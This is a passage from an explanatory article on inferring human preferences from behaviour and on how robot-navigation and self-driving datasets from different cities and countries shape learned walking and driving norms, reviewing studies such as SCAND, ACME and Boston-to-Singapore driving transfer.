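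Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the idea with an expert who walked to the nearest of three goals in a maze while avoiding lava. Repeated demonstrations in one maze revealed only the nearest goal. Demonstrations in three mazes that the algorithm chose revealed all three goals and most of the lava. Random mazes did worse, and some had no solution, so the expert could show nothing in them.

Simulated movement tasks gave more mixed results. Each method received 50 demonstrations and was scored on unfamiliar versions of a task, with 100 for expert performance and 0 for random actions. In a maze with continuous movement, the reward inferred from one environment scored 52, and the reward inferred from chosen environments scored 71. In two of the three tasks with simulated bodies, randomly picked environments did about as well as chosen ones, so variety probably mattered more than careful selection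 in those tasks. In the third, a swimming task, behaviour cloning from a single environment scored 130, compared with 69 for the reward inferred from chosen environments. Copying the movements evidently worked even when gravity and the swimmer's body changed, so an inferred reward does not always transfer better than a copied policy.

Engineers may not need to build anything to use such a method. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that for driving, a different car, location or time of day counts as a different environment. But the algorithm can only choose from the environments it is given, so if they are all university campuses, it will pick the most informative campus.

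### Separating preferences from mistakes

All these methods assume something about how people turn preferences into actions. Suppose people wait in three quarters of the meetings where the wait is 4 seconds. A common model makes the cheaper option more likely without making it certain:

P(wait) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−c(0.5w − t)))

The number c measures how reliably people choose the option they prefer. If c is 1, the observed frequency implies a w of about 10, and if c is 0.25, it implies about 17. A mild preference that people act on reliably can therefore produce the same frequency as a strong one that they act on erratically. A second layout can distinguish the two. If the same people wait half the time when the wait is 6 seconds, w is 12 and c is about 0.55.

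This works only if people's mistakes are random in the way the formula describes. Someone who expects every wait to last half as long as it does will wait in exactly the same corridors as someone who judges time correctly and cares twice as much about personal space, so observing them in more corridors will never distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a general objection. They describe a person as a reward combined with a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, and for any reward, some planner would produce that policy. The pedestrian who waits may want to keep a distance and plan well, may want to intrude but plan so badly that they always do the opposite, or may want nothing and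 act from habit. All three accounts predict the same behaviour in every environment.

Preferring the simplest account of the behaviour doesn't settle what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and they argue that this favours absurd accounts. Any account has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy. The account "the agent wants nothing and follows this policy" contains hardly anything else, so it is close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish wanting to keep a distance from wanting to intrude.

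A sensible account is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, it would have to include how much an irrelevant number changes the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is longer, and they support this qualitatively. Their proofs also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could make any description short.

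Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to supply *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Some people have tried to avoid this by measuring simplicity differently. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help, because the absurd accounts of behaviour also run quickly. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the standard absurd accounts, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other absurd accounts could divide the complexity in whatever proportion the rule requires.

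Another reply is to look at how the person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has a better hand. An observer could examine her decision procedure to see whether she was weighing the cards or his confidence, but only if they already knew what each part of the procedure represented. Working that out for a human brain is a hard problem too.

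A more practical reply is to accept some assumptions but keep them weak. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a method that starts by assuming people are roughly rational, then adjusts its model of their planning to fit their behaviour. They also observe that people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so people must share some normative assumptions that engineers could try to identify and build in. But this agreement has limits, as they cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Engineers who build in such judgements must therefore choose whose to use, as they do when they choose demonstrators.

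The objection probably matters less in a corridor than its generality suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that current methods work well on many well-specified problems, and few people find walking past each other difficult. If a robot only has to behave as people do, any pair of planner and reward that reproduces their behaviour will do. The choice among these pairs matters when engineers want the robot to improve on its demonstrators. They then have to decide whether the pedestrian who refused the 10-second wait was acting on a real preference or was just impatient, and they cannot settle that with more recordings of the same kind.

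### What a room reveals about the people who use it

People also leave evidence of their preferences in the places they use. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a robot that Alice sends to a purple door, forgetting to tell it to avoid a vase in the middle of the room. Alice has been walking around the room herself, and the vase is still intact. She would probably have broken it if she had walked carelessly, so the robot infers that she wanted to keep it whole and goes around it.

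The algorithm simulates what Alice might have done under each possible reward, then picks the reward that makes the room's present state most likely. In one simulated test, the robot had no instructions, but a basket that had started out empty held two apples. The robot inferred that Alice wanted apples and began to pick them. With two other methods, which only penalised changes to the room, the robot picked none.

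A single snapshot also leaves preferences ambiguous. In another test, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and also that she disliked batteries, because either preference would explain the missing battery. The robot still correctly put the second battery in the train. With a different task, the same mistake could have led it to throw batteries away.

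The layout also limits what a robot can infer from a snapshot. When the vase stood far from Alice's route and the robot knew where she had started, the unbroken vase was no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot broke it on the way to a different goal. When the robot treated every starting point as equally likely, some of the possible routes passed the vase, and the robot avoided it.

Shah and colleagues had to specify how the room works, which features might matter, and how long Alice had been there. If the specified time was far too long, the algorithm inferred from two apples in the basket that Alice had little interest in apples. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the hand-written features with learned ones and trained a model to work backwards from a state to the actions that probably led to it. Their algorithm reproduced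 a simulated robot's skill from a single state. Both methods detect only preferences that people have acted on. As Shah and colleagues point out, people want oxygen in the air, but its presence isn't evidence that they did anything to keep it there.

A room also reflects the choices of whoever last arranged it, who may not be the person the robot is meant to serve. For example, a robot that learns from the tidy homes in real-estate videos might infer that people want bare kitchen counters, and put away the kettle after every cup of tea.

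## Recordings of people and robots walking in different countries

The corridors and percentages in the earlier examples were invented. Field recordings can show whether real pedestrians behave differently from place to place, and which places robot training datasets come from. Showing that local norms caused a difference is harder, because teams in different countries usually use different robots and record in different kinds of buildings.

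### One campus in Texas

In *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) released 8.7 hours of recordings of robots moving among pedestrians at the University of Texas at Austin. Four people, including Karnan and Nair, drove a four-legged Spot and a wheeled Jackal by joystick, walking about two metres behind. They made 138 recordings during busy hours, covering 25 miles, and on two game days they drove near the football stadium. Most of the people they met were students and university staff.

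The team set out to record socially compliant driving, and one example photograph shows a robot keeping to the right of the road. They warn that data from a single city may contain regional biases, such as keeping right and overtaking on the left, and that researchers need algorithms and tests that work under other local norms.

The choice of driver may matter as well. Karnan and colleagues used 16 recordings of two demonstrators on the same campus road to train and test a network that told them apart from ten seconds of sensor readings and joystick movements. On four held-out recordings, the network was right 74.48% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Driving style may not explain all of this, because the test set was small and the laser scans could have shown how busy the road was on a particular day. But if the two styles do differ, a robot trained on only one of these drivers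 would have picked up different habits depending on which driver it learned from, even on the same road.

Karnan and colleagues then trained a policy on SCAND by behaviour cloning and asked 14 people to rate it. In one test the participant stood in the robot's way, and in the other the participant and robot started 10 metres apart and swapped places. On a scale of 1 to 5, the cloned policy averaged 4.39 for social compliance and 4.71 for safety, compared with 2.86 and 2.89 for a standard planner with no social rules.

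The paper does not report where the participants came from. The University of Texas gave ethics approval, so they were probably in Austin, and many may have shared the habits of the people in the recordings. If so, the ratings show that the robot met local expectations better than a planner without social rules. They don't show how it would do among people who keep left, because none of the raters are known to come from such a place.

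SCAND also contains fewer head-on meetings than its length suggests, which matters because a robot learns little about which side to pass on from following a crowd. The team tagged moving with the flow of pedestrians 74 times and moving against it 22 times. ACME, the five-country dataset, has more tags for moving against the flow (2,234) than for moving with it (1,196).

### Where the recordings go next

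Other projects inherit SCAND's location when they reuse it. *ViNT* (2023), a navigation model for many kinds of robot, learned from more than 100 hours of other researchers' recordings, including five hours of SCAND. The paper's table of training data lists the environment for those five hours as "sidewalks" and doesn't name the city. SCAND probably has more influence on how the model behaves around pedestrians than its small share of the data suggests, because at least 30 of the other hours come from off-road driving, where the robots presumably met few people.

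Two newer models, *VISTA* (2026) and *NavWM* (2026), were also trained partly on SCAND. *VISTA* describes its training data by the objects in view, reporting for example that bushes appear in 58.9% of SCAND. Such figures help an engineer guess whether the robot will cope with a garden, but not which side of a path it will take. *NavWM* discarded all backward movements, as earlier projects had done. This is a reasonable simplification, but it would also remove any occasion when a driver backed the robot out of a doorway to let someone through.

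*Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* (Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues, 2023) introduces MuSoHu, a dataset recorded by people instead of robots. Thirteen people walked wearing a helmet fitted with a robot's sensors, and recorded about 20 hours at George Mason University and in the surrounding Washington DC area, including a shopping centre and the National Mall. The team often recorded the same route three times, at a casual pace, at a neutral pace and in a rush, so that a robot could learn how being in a hurry changes the way people treat each other. They hope other groups will copy the helmet and record in other countries.

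*MUSON* (2025), a dataset derived from MuSoHu, lists eight kinds of place, including parks, libraries and supermarkets. These places are varied, but presumably all are near Washington.

### Which side people pass on

ACME offers the broadest direct comparison of passing sides, because the team filmed pedestrians from above in four of its five countries. Whenever two moving people came within 4 metres of each other, Marpally and colleagues calculated each person's position relative to the other's walking direction when they were closest. In Germany and the United States, people mostly passed on the right. In Singapore and at a Japanese science museum, they tended to pass on the left, though less so in narrow corridors. The Spanish site had no overhead camera, so the team's statement that people in Spain keep right rests on general knowledge.

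The preferred side tended to match the side on which people drive, but a traffic code could still mislead an engineer looking for the walking norm. *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (2009) notes that in some areas of Great Britain, where cars keep left, pedestrians keep right. It suggests that a side preference emerges because people avoid each other more easily when both favour the same side, whichever side that is. In the simulation in *A Microscopic “Social Norm” Model*, the Osaka study, rotating the apparent position of an oncoming person in the opposite direction is one way to switch from the Japanese norm to the continental European one.

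The habit seems to be much weaker when there is nobody to avoid. In *An investigation of left/right driving rules on deviations while walking*, Thomas, Churches and colleagues (2017) had 36 students in Australia and 34 in Switzerland carry a tray of drinks through an empty doorway. The Swiss group, from a country that drives on the right, passed an average of 6.4 mm to the right of centre and the Australian group 1.3 mm, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even the Swiss deviation was far smaller than the 15 to 20 cm that pedestrians in Michigan moved over for Vulcan. The 2009 crowd experiment also found a much stronger bias when people had to adjust to each other. Recordings of people walking alone would therefore contain little trace of the norm, even if they came from many countries.

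People may also not mind which side a robot uses. *Evaluating the comfort of robot paths in varying-width corridors* cites an earlier finding that the national driving side did not significantly affect how observers rated robots that followed a corridor wall. Its own participants, all Japanese, rarely mentioned traffic rules when explaining their preferences. But they never saw mirrored versions of the routes, so the study could not distinguish a preference for the left from a preference for the route's shape.

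Some walking norms affect safety more than others. *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours* compares people at three crossings in Strasbourg with people at four in Nagoya, all on roads with a 50 km/h speed limit. According to *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024), the Japanese pedestrians were half as likely as the French to be influenced by other people when crossing at a red light. A delivery robot trained on recordings from Strasbourg might learn to follow a crowd across the road at a red light, and it would probably do the same in Nagoya.

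### Bumping into strangers in Texas and Israel

Xiao, Mead and Mirsky (2023), in *Bi-cultural Investigation of Collisions in Social Navigation*, compared how often strangers collide in two countries. In 245 encounters, members of the research team walked straight towards pedestrians on a university campus and moved to one side when they were about a metre away. In some encounters they looked in the direction they were about to move, and in others the opposite way. The researchers recorded a full conflict if the two people gently bumped into each other, and a partial one if they brushed past each other or had to dodge abruptly.

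| Country | Confederate's gaze | Encounters | Full contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Matched the movement | 60 | 0% |
| United States | Misleading | 85 | 3% |
| Israel | Matched the movement | 52 | 23% |
| Israel | Misleading | 48 | 54% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference between 3% and 54%. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to culture and suggest that people in Israel are less averse to contact with strangers. They expect an American robot to struggle in an Israeli crowd because people would keep coming closer than it predicted. They expect an Israeli robot to seem aggressive in the United States.

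But the two experiments differed in other ways. The American one took place in a hallway and the Israeli one on an enclosed sidewalk, where pedestrians may have had less room to dodge. The researchers also used different confederates in each country, choosing people native to each culture. *Unclogging Our Arteries* (Hart, Mirsky and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of the American experiment, in which the confederates were two women from the research team who had practised looking one way and walking the other. With a gap of only a metre, a confederate who turned slightly later or walked slightly faster would bump into more people. Somebody also had to judge whether a touch was a bump or a brush. The comparison would be much stronger if several confederates each worked in both countries, in corridors of the same width.

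The evidence on passing sides is weaker. In the United States, 46% of encounters led to some kind of conflict when the confederate moved left, compared with 31% when the confederate moved right. Xiao and colleagues call this difference significant, but Hart and colleagues found no significant effect of side in their 116 encounters. In Israel, full contact was about as common when the confederate moved left (35%) as when the confederate moved right (40%), so Xiao and colleagues conclude that keeping right is not the default there. The figures for partial conflicts can't confirm or refute this because they are inconsistent. They imply about 13 partial conflicts in the 100 Israeli encounters when split by gaze, but about 45 when split by side.

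Hart and colleagues also used the American convention when they tested a robot in a hallway built from office partitions in Austin. Because North Americans usually pass on the right, the robot always moved to its left. It also turned too late for most people to react. In preliminary trials, the robot and the person came into conflict every time. The team wanted this result because it meant that anyone who avoided the robot in the main experiment had probably understood its signals. The trials don't show how much the robot's choice of side and its late turn each contributed to the conflicts.

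### What differs between ACME's sites

ACME contains 29.35 hours of robot recordings, and no two of its countries supplied the same kind.

| Country | Hours | Sites | Robots | People in the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 8.9 | Museum, one campus | Suitcase robots held by the operator | Bodies masked at the museum, faces blurred on campus |
| United States | 8.2 | Three campuses | Suitcase robot, service robot, wheeled rover | Unaltered at two sites, faces blurred at one |
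| Singapore | 6.5 | One campus | Small four-legged robot | Faces blurred |
| Spain | 3.3 | One campus | Service robot 1.33 m tall | Bodies masked |
| Germany | 2.4 | One campus | Four-legged robot | Bodies masked |

About 53% of the hours come from Japan and Singapore, where the team expects people to keep left, and 47% from countries where it expects them to keep right. A policy trained on all of ACME might be as unreliable as the robot in the earlier even-split example, unless the policy could recognise where it was.

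The recordings contain many cues to the country where they were made, but some are misleading. Each institution's ethics board set its own privacy rules, so the masking of bodies and blurring of faces vary by site, and a network could use these differences to identify the country. The only unaltered recordings are American, and a robot in use also sees people unmasked. A policy that relied on this cue might therefore treat every place as the United States and keep right in Tokyo. Marpally and colleagues supply outlines and body positions for the masked pedestrians, mainly to help vision software. A policy that used only these or the laser scans would avoid the problem.

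In the overhead recordings, Japan and Singapore account for 60% of the hours but 81% of the tracked pedestrians, because their sites were more crowded. If a model were trained on these recordings to predict how people walk, its training data would contain about four examples from Japan or Singapore for every one from Germany or the United States.

How people operated the robots affected how often the robots spoke. In Singapore and Spain, remote operators played phrases such as "Excuse Me" through a loudspeaker. In Japan, the operator walked along holding the suitcase, said "Excuse Me" aloud when necessary and pressed a button to log it. The two sites in Japan recorded about as many hours as the other two, but speech was much rarer there. Marpally and colleagues attribute this difference, which a reader could easily put down to Japanese reserve, to the method of operation. Pedestrians responded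 to the person holding the suitcase, who was good at getting through crowds, whereas remote operators had less control and spoke more often.

Every ACME recording of speech in Japan comes from a suitcase robot, but none of the speech recordings from Singapore or Spain do. A policy that learned to speak less in Japan would fit the data, even if Japanese pedestrians would have welcomed a warning. The Singapore robot, at most 40 cm tall, announced itself in a wider range of situations than the Spanish one, probably because its size made people less likely to notice it.

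The ACME team chose its locations using published curation guidelines and filtered out recordings without pedestrians, which makes the dataset denser in social situations than SCAND or MuSoHu. Operators discarded recordings in which a passer-by came up to talk. However, operators in Bonn sometimes drove the robot up to people on purpose to see how they would react. The team kept and labelled these encounters, so users who want only ordinary driving can remove them.

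### Personal space and walking speed

Distance norms are harder to compare than passing sides because they depend on the building. Marpally and colleagues measured how close people came to each other in each direction. At the three sites with suitable data, people left less space to the side in corridors than in open areas. The team warns against drawing strong conclusions about culture from the sideways distances, since corridors classed as "wide" may differ in width.

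In open areas, people kept a similar amount of space in front of them in every country, with slightly less in Germany and slightly more in the United States. In corridors, they kept more space in the United States and Singapore, at around 2.5 metres. These differences are modest compared with the Israeli result, but ACME's averages describe ordinary walking, whereas Xiao and colleagues staged encounters in which somebody had to give way at the last moment.

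Marpally and colleagues also cite a global survey which found that preferred distances differ widely between countries. As The Psychologist points out, the survey asked people what distance they thought they would prefer and did not observe their behavior. A policy trained in a crowded station could therefore come closer to passengers than those passengers would say they like.

Walking speed varied more between sites than between layouts within a site, and Marpally and colleagues conclude that culture and the general character of a location matter more than the layout. Their explanations mostly concern the location. Museum visitors slow down to look at exhibits, people at the crowded Japanese sites had little room, and the faster walkers in Bonn and Singapore were often outdoors. A robot trained at the museum might learn to walk slowly, but that would not be evidence of a Japanese norm.

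### Testing a model in unfamiliar places

If the places where a model is trained shape its behaviour, it should do worse in other places. Marpally and colleagues tested ViNT and a related model, NoMaD, on three datasets. They measured how far the end of each model's predicted path was from the end of the path the demonstrator took.

| Test data | Where the team recorded it | ViNT's final error | NoMaD's final error |
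|---|---|---|---|
| SCAND | Austin | 0.46 m | 0.79 m |
| MuSoHu | Washington area | 0.83 m | 1.53 m |
| ACME | Five countries | 0.85 m | 1.44 m |

ViNT's error was almost twice as large on ACME, which includes recordings from other countries, as on SCAND, which was recorded in Texas. Its error was nearly as large on MuSoHu, whose walkers live in the same country as SCAND's and presumably keep to the same side of the path. NoMaD did worse on MuSoHu than on ACME. Almost all of the drop in performance can therefore occur within the United States.

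The simplest explanation is that both models had an advantage on SCAND because, as Marpally and colleagues note, they trained on it. The recordings also differ physically. MuSoHu's sensors were worn on walkers' heads, so they sat higher than most robots' sensors and bobbed with each step, and its scenes are often narrow and empty. ACME has more people close to the robot. A conventional route planner failed about twice as often per minute on ACME as on SCAND, usually because a pedestrian was standing on its target point. The planner hadn't learned from recordings in any country, so its failures show that ACME's scenes are harder for reasons unrelated to copied norms.

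The benchmark doesn't show that norms make no difference, either. Suppose a model chose the wrong side in 5% of the test clips, and each mistake put the end of its path a metre further from the demonstrator's. The average error would rise by only 5 cm. Those mistakes could cause a lot of trouble in a corridor, but a 5 cm rise would be hard to detect among differences of 40 cm with other causes. The ACME figure also averages over all five countries, including the United States, which accounts for 28% of the hours. Errors from head-on meetings alone, broken down by site, would be more informative, although each site's robot would still complicate the comparison.

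The same problem affects the team's test of models that predict pedestrians' paths. The models had been trained on two small, long-used collections of pedestrian recordings. For the newest model, the average gap between predicted and actual positions was 0.21 m on unseen scenes from those collections, 0.31 m on ACME, and 0.54 m on ACME when the team counted only people who were moving. These results show that the models do worse on ACME as a whole. Marpally and colleagues present them as evidence that such models do not generalise well across cultures and locations, but they do not show whether the models do worse in Singapore than in Michigan because of how people walk there.

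### Two robots in two countries

A laboratory allows more control than a field recording. For *Bi3*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment at the University of Michigan and in Toulouse, with 74 participants in pairs. Each pair built towers of blocks in a space 3.5 metres square, walking back and forth for the pieces, while a robot kept crossing their path. The robot used five methods of predicting where people would go, and the participants rated each one.

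The experiments in the two countries used the same layout, task and most of the same control software, but different robots. Michigan used a Stretch weighing 24.5 kg, and Toulouse used a PR2 weighing 227 kg, with a base about twice as wide. In Toulouse the robot stayed further from people, moved faster and less smoothly, and took less direct routes. Stratton and colleagues suggest that the larger robot needed longer paths to get around people, or that cultural differences played a part. They say they can't attribute the differences to either the robot or the culture, because both changed between sites.

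A company that chose its software from the Toulouse ratings would have picked a different method from one that used the Michigan ratings. Of the five methods, Toulouse participants gave a neural network trained on older pedestrian recordings the highest average score for competence (5.36 out of 9) and the lowest for discomfort (2.28). Michigan participants gave the same network the lowest score for competence (4.56) and the highest for discomfort (3.00). They gave their best scores to a method that treats people as if they were standing still.

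The reversal may not hold in a larger sample. Only 17 people in Michigan contributed ratings, because participants there could opt out, and individual scores varied much more than the averages did. Even if the reversal holds, it might reflect how people feel about a neural network steering a heavy robot compared with a light one. Running both robots at both sites would separate the effect of the robot from the effect of the site.

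ACME already contains something close to such a comparison. Operators walked the same type of suitcase robot around a campus at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States and one at Keio University in Japan, for about an hour and a half each. Most of the other differences between ACME's countries are smaller between these two sets of recordings, although the cameras and the privacy masking still differ. But pedestrians mostly responded to the person holding the suitcase, so the recordings may be better evidence of how people in each country pass each other than of how they treat a robot.

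## Experiments that change a robot's or car's demonstrators or location

Testing whether demonstrators shape an agent requires changing the demonstrators and keeping everything else the same. The robot trials in Michigan and Toulouse could not do this, but Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) came close in *Culturally-attuned AI* with an online cooking game. They recorded two groups of people in the same simulated kitchen and gave both sets of recordings to the same learning algorithm.

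### Two groups of cooks in one kitchen

Players had 60 seconds to cook as many onion soups as they could. Each soup took three onions and earned 10 points. Each player's onions were close to the stove. A second cook, on the other side of a counter, had to walk much further for onions and called for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed. Players did not know that a computer controlled this cook. They could help by leaving an onion on a shared part of the counter, but this took time away from their own soups.

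All 300 players lived in the United States. In the first round, the 110 who identified as Latino shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and the 190 who identified as White shared 0.14. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less than half the standard deviation within either group, so the groups overlapped a great deal. Culture may not explain the whole gap. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and the team names gender and political leaning as other influences worth studying. Players also lost no money by sharing, because their pay did not depend on how much soup they made.

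The team then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward function for each group. The training data were 2,958 short recordings from the first round, each running from when a player picked up an onion until they put it down. In 16% of them, the player gave the onion away. With the value of having onions in one's own pot set to 1, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 in the reward learned from Latino players and 0.08 in the one learned from White players. The researchers chose which features of the kitchen the reward could depend on, but these two values were estimated from the players' behavior.

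In each of six new kitchen layouts, including some where sharing took more steps than cooking, the agent trained on Latino players still valued sharing more highly, relative to cooking, than the agent trained on White players did.

The difference between the agents also carried over to a task without onions. An agent with some savings and a regular salary had to decide, 100 times in a row, whether to give one unit of money to a poorer neighbour. The researchers specified by hand that "other agent has onion" in the kitchen corresponds to "other agent has the resource" here. The agent with the Latino players' weights donated more often. This follows almost directly from the weights, since an agent that gets a reward of 0.27 when its neighbour has money has more reason to donate than one that gets 0.08. Testing whether the human players would differ in the same way would be more informative,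 but Oliveira and colleagues leave that to future work. They cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition, so generosity in one game may be a poor predictor of generosity in another.

The same experiment contains stronger evidence about the circumstances of recording, because the team assigned them at random. In the second round, players moved to the side with the long walk, where half had a partner that left onions for them and half had one that never did. When they returned to the easy side for the third round, the players who had received help shared about twice as much as in the first round, while the others barely changed. For comparison, the Latino average in the first round was 1.7 times the White average. The difference between Latino and White players was statistically significant only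 in that round, which is the one the team used for training. If the team had trained on the third round instead, the same people would probably have produced different rewards, depending on whether their computer partner had helped them in the second.

### Where driving data comes from

Driving researchers usually vary the location rather than the demonstrators, and they can only use locations that someone has recorded. In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found 647 papers since 2012 that introduced a real-world driving dataset. Together these datasets cover nearly 50 countries, but most research relies on KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. Even work on driving in new cities tends to use the same few datasets.

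| Dataset | Where the recordings come from |
|---|---|
| KITTI | In and around Karlsruhe, Germany |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore |
| Waymo Open Dataset | A few US cities |
| nuPlan, and the NAVSIM benchmark based on it | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore |
| NVIDIA's Physical AI Autonomous Vehicles | Thousands of cities in 25 countries, across the US and Europe |

A dataset that covers several cities may still take most of its scenes from one. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) reports that 74% of NAVSIM's training scenes come from Las Vegas and 6% from Singapore, the only one of its cities where people drive on the left. Smaller datasets are also narrow. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) surveyed 78 street-scene datasets and found that the 59 that name their countries cover an average of 1.8 countries each and include very little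 rural driving.

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that a model trained on US highways may behave implausibly in the dense, mixed traffic of South and Southeast Asian cities. Yoo and colleagues ran a recent driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, on neglected datasets from India and Northern Europe. It misread traffic lights and misjudged which road users to prioritize. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the model fails there.

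### From Boston to Singapore

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) ran the most useful test of a change of city in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*. They used behaviour cloning to train one policy on 3,200 nine-second scenes from Boston and another, with the same network, on 3,200 from Singapore. They then ran both in a simulator and counted how often a car reached its destination in time. The policies received the positions of lanes and nearby vehicles directly, so differences in cameras, weather or the look of road signs could not affect the result.

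To find out how much the side of the road mattered, the team also flipped the maps left to right, which put Singapore's traffic on the right.

| Training city | Success at home | Success in the other city | Other city, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Singapore | 55.5% | 36.7% | 38.2% |

In Singapore, the Boston-trained policy did 13.2 percentage points worse than the local one, and mirroring the map recovered 1.7 points. In Boston, the Singapore-trained policy did 19.1 points worse than the local one, and mirroring recovered 1.5. Driving on opposite sides of the road, the best-known difference in driving norms between the two cities, therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of the loss. The rest could come from road shapes, junctions, lane widths, traffic density or other local habits, and mirroring cannot separate these. Neither policy performed well even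 in its own city, so the proportions might differ for a better-trained policy.

The kinds of failure suggest that differences between the cities' roads matter more than differences between their drivers' habits. The Boston policy failed in 57.7% of the Singapore scenes. It left the road in 36.0% and ran out of time in 20.5%. Leaving the road reflects a lack of skill, since drivers in neither city favour it. But the side of the road that people drive on can still cause the worst individual failures. In one Boston scene, the Singapore policy drifted left into the oncoming lane and collided head-on after 3.6 seconds.

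Wang and colleagues then let the Boston policy practise on a map of Singapore, in simulated traffic where every car ran the same policy. It earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A further penalty discouraged it from straying from its original Boston behaviour. Its success rate in Singapore rose from 42% to between 87% and 94%, without any recordings of Singaporean drivers. Cloning 3,200 scenes of Singaporean drivers gave only 55%. The Boston policy evidently lacked mainly practice on Singapore's roads.

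That result is encouraging for getting a car around Singapore, but it is weaker evidence about norms. The penalty preserves the Boston drivers' habits wherever the map does not force a change, so the car may still merge as Boston drivers do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that maps do not capture local driving culture well. Their score for realistic driving compares the cars' movements with those of local drivers but does not directly measure horn use or courtesy gestures.

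*TerraZero* (2026) goes further by using no demonstrations. A policy trained only on maps of US cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, against 0.748 for one whose training maps included Singapore. It had apparently learned to follow the direction of the lanes, which works on either side of the road because the map shows the driving side. Maps don't show every convention, such as who goes first when two queues of cars merge, and a hospital corridor has no lanes to follow.

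### Streets a model remembers

Models that drive from camera images also do worse outside the places where they were trained. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a test of one such model, SparseDrive, trained only on the Boston part of nuScenes. The test measures error as the distance between the model's planned path and the path the human driver took.

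| Test location | Error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| One-North, Singapore | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

The three Singapore districts have the same traffic code and driving side, but the collision rate in Holland Village was five times that in Queenstown, so something other than national norms must explain the difference.

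The Boston figures may also be too favorable. The usual training and test sets of nuScenes overlap geographically by about 85%, so a model can do well by memorizing the streets. When Poh and colleagues trained SparseDrive on nuScenes with separate streets for training and testing, its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. Both sets still came from Boston and Singapore. Some of the rise could reflect harder test scenes, but a car may drive much worse on unfamiliar streets even within the same city.

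The team ran a cleaner comparison on NAVSIM, where 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each model once on the original data and once on data from streets that were not in the test scenes, then tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had trained on these scenes, but the version trained on the original data had often seen other drives along the same streets. On a driving score out of 100, three models with cameras or other sensors lost between 3.4 and 6.1 points when the streets were new to them. A model with no sensors, which could not recognise a place, lost 1.5. DiffusionDrive lost the most, and the gap between its two versions was 6.9 points where the original training drives had passed and 0.7 elsewhere. Versions trained on the original data also predicted stretches of road that no camera could see.

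This kind of memory is easy to mistake for local culture. Removing Pittsburgh from the training data lowered two models' scores by about 11 points on Pittsburgh scenes and by less than one point in the other cities. Pittsburgh happens to be famous for the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turning left goes ahead of the oncoming traffic when the light turns green. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Drive Anywhere*, give this habit as an example of a norm that could confuse a car from elsewhere.

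One version of DiffusionDrive had trained on Pittsburgh drivers, but not on the streets in the test. It scored 16.1 points lower there than the version that had trained on those streets. On Pittsburgh streets that were new to both versions, the gap was only 2.7 points. This suggests that the models in the experiment that removed the city did worse because they lacked training on its streets rather than on its drivers, although the two experiments used different test scenes, so their numbers are not strictly comparable.

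Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) disagree that memory matters this much. In *Driving on Memory*, they also removed Pittsburgh and found no loss for another leading model, DrivoR. Their benchmark relies partly on computer-generated views from positions the recording car never occupied. Poh and colleagues used only real recordings and leave open whether memory helps with generated views.

One of their results suggests that the mix of cities also matters. The version of the data with separate streets had about 50% more Singapore training scenes. On Singapore streets that were new to both versions, one model scored 3.7 points higher with the extra scenes. The advantage disappeared when the team left out about ten drives by a single vehicle, and a direct test of the explanation was inconclusive.

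### Other moves between places

Cars also need to predict what other drivers will do, and a predictor trained in one city learns how that city's drivers behave. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) puts several datasets into a common format to test such predictors. Each model saw 2 seconds of a vehicle's movement and forecast the next 6. The comparison between cities used only nuPlan, which avoids differences between companies' datasets. Wang and colleagues cite the work as evidence that even the best predictors struggle in new cities.

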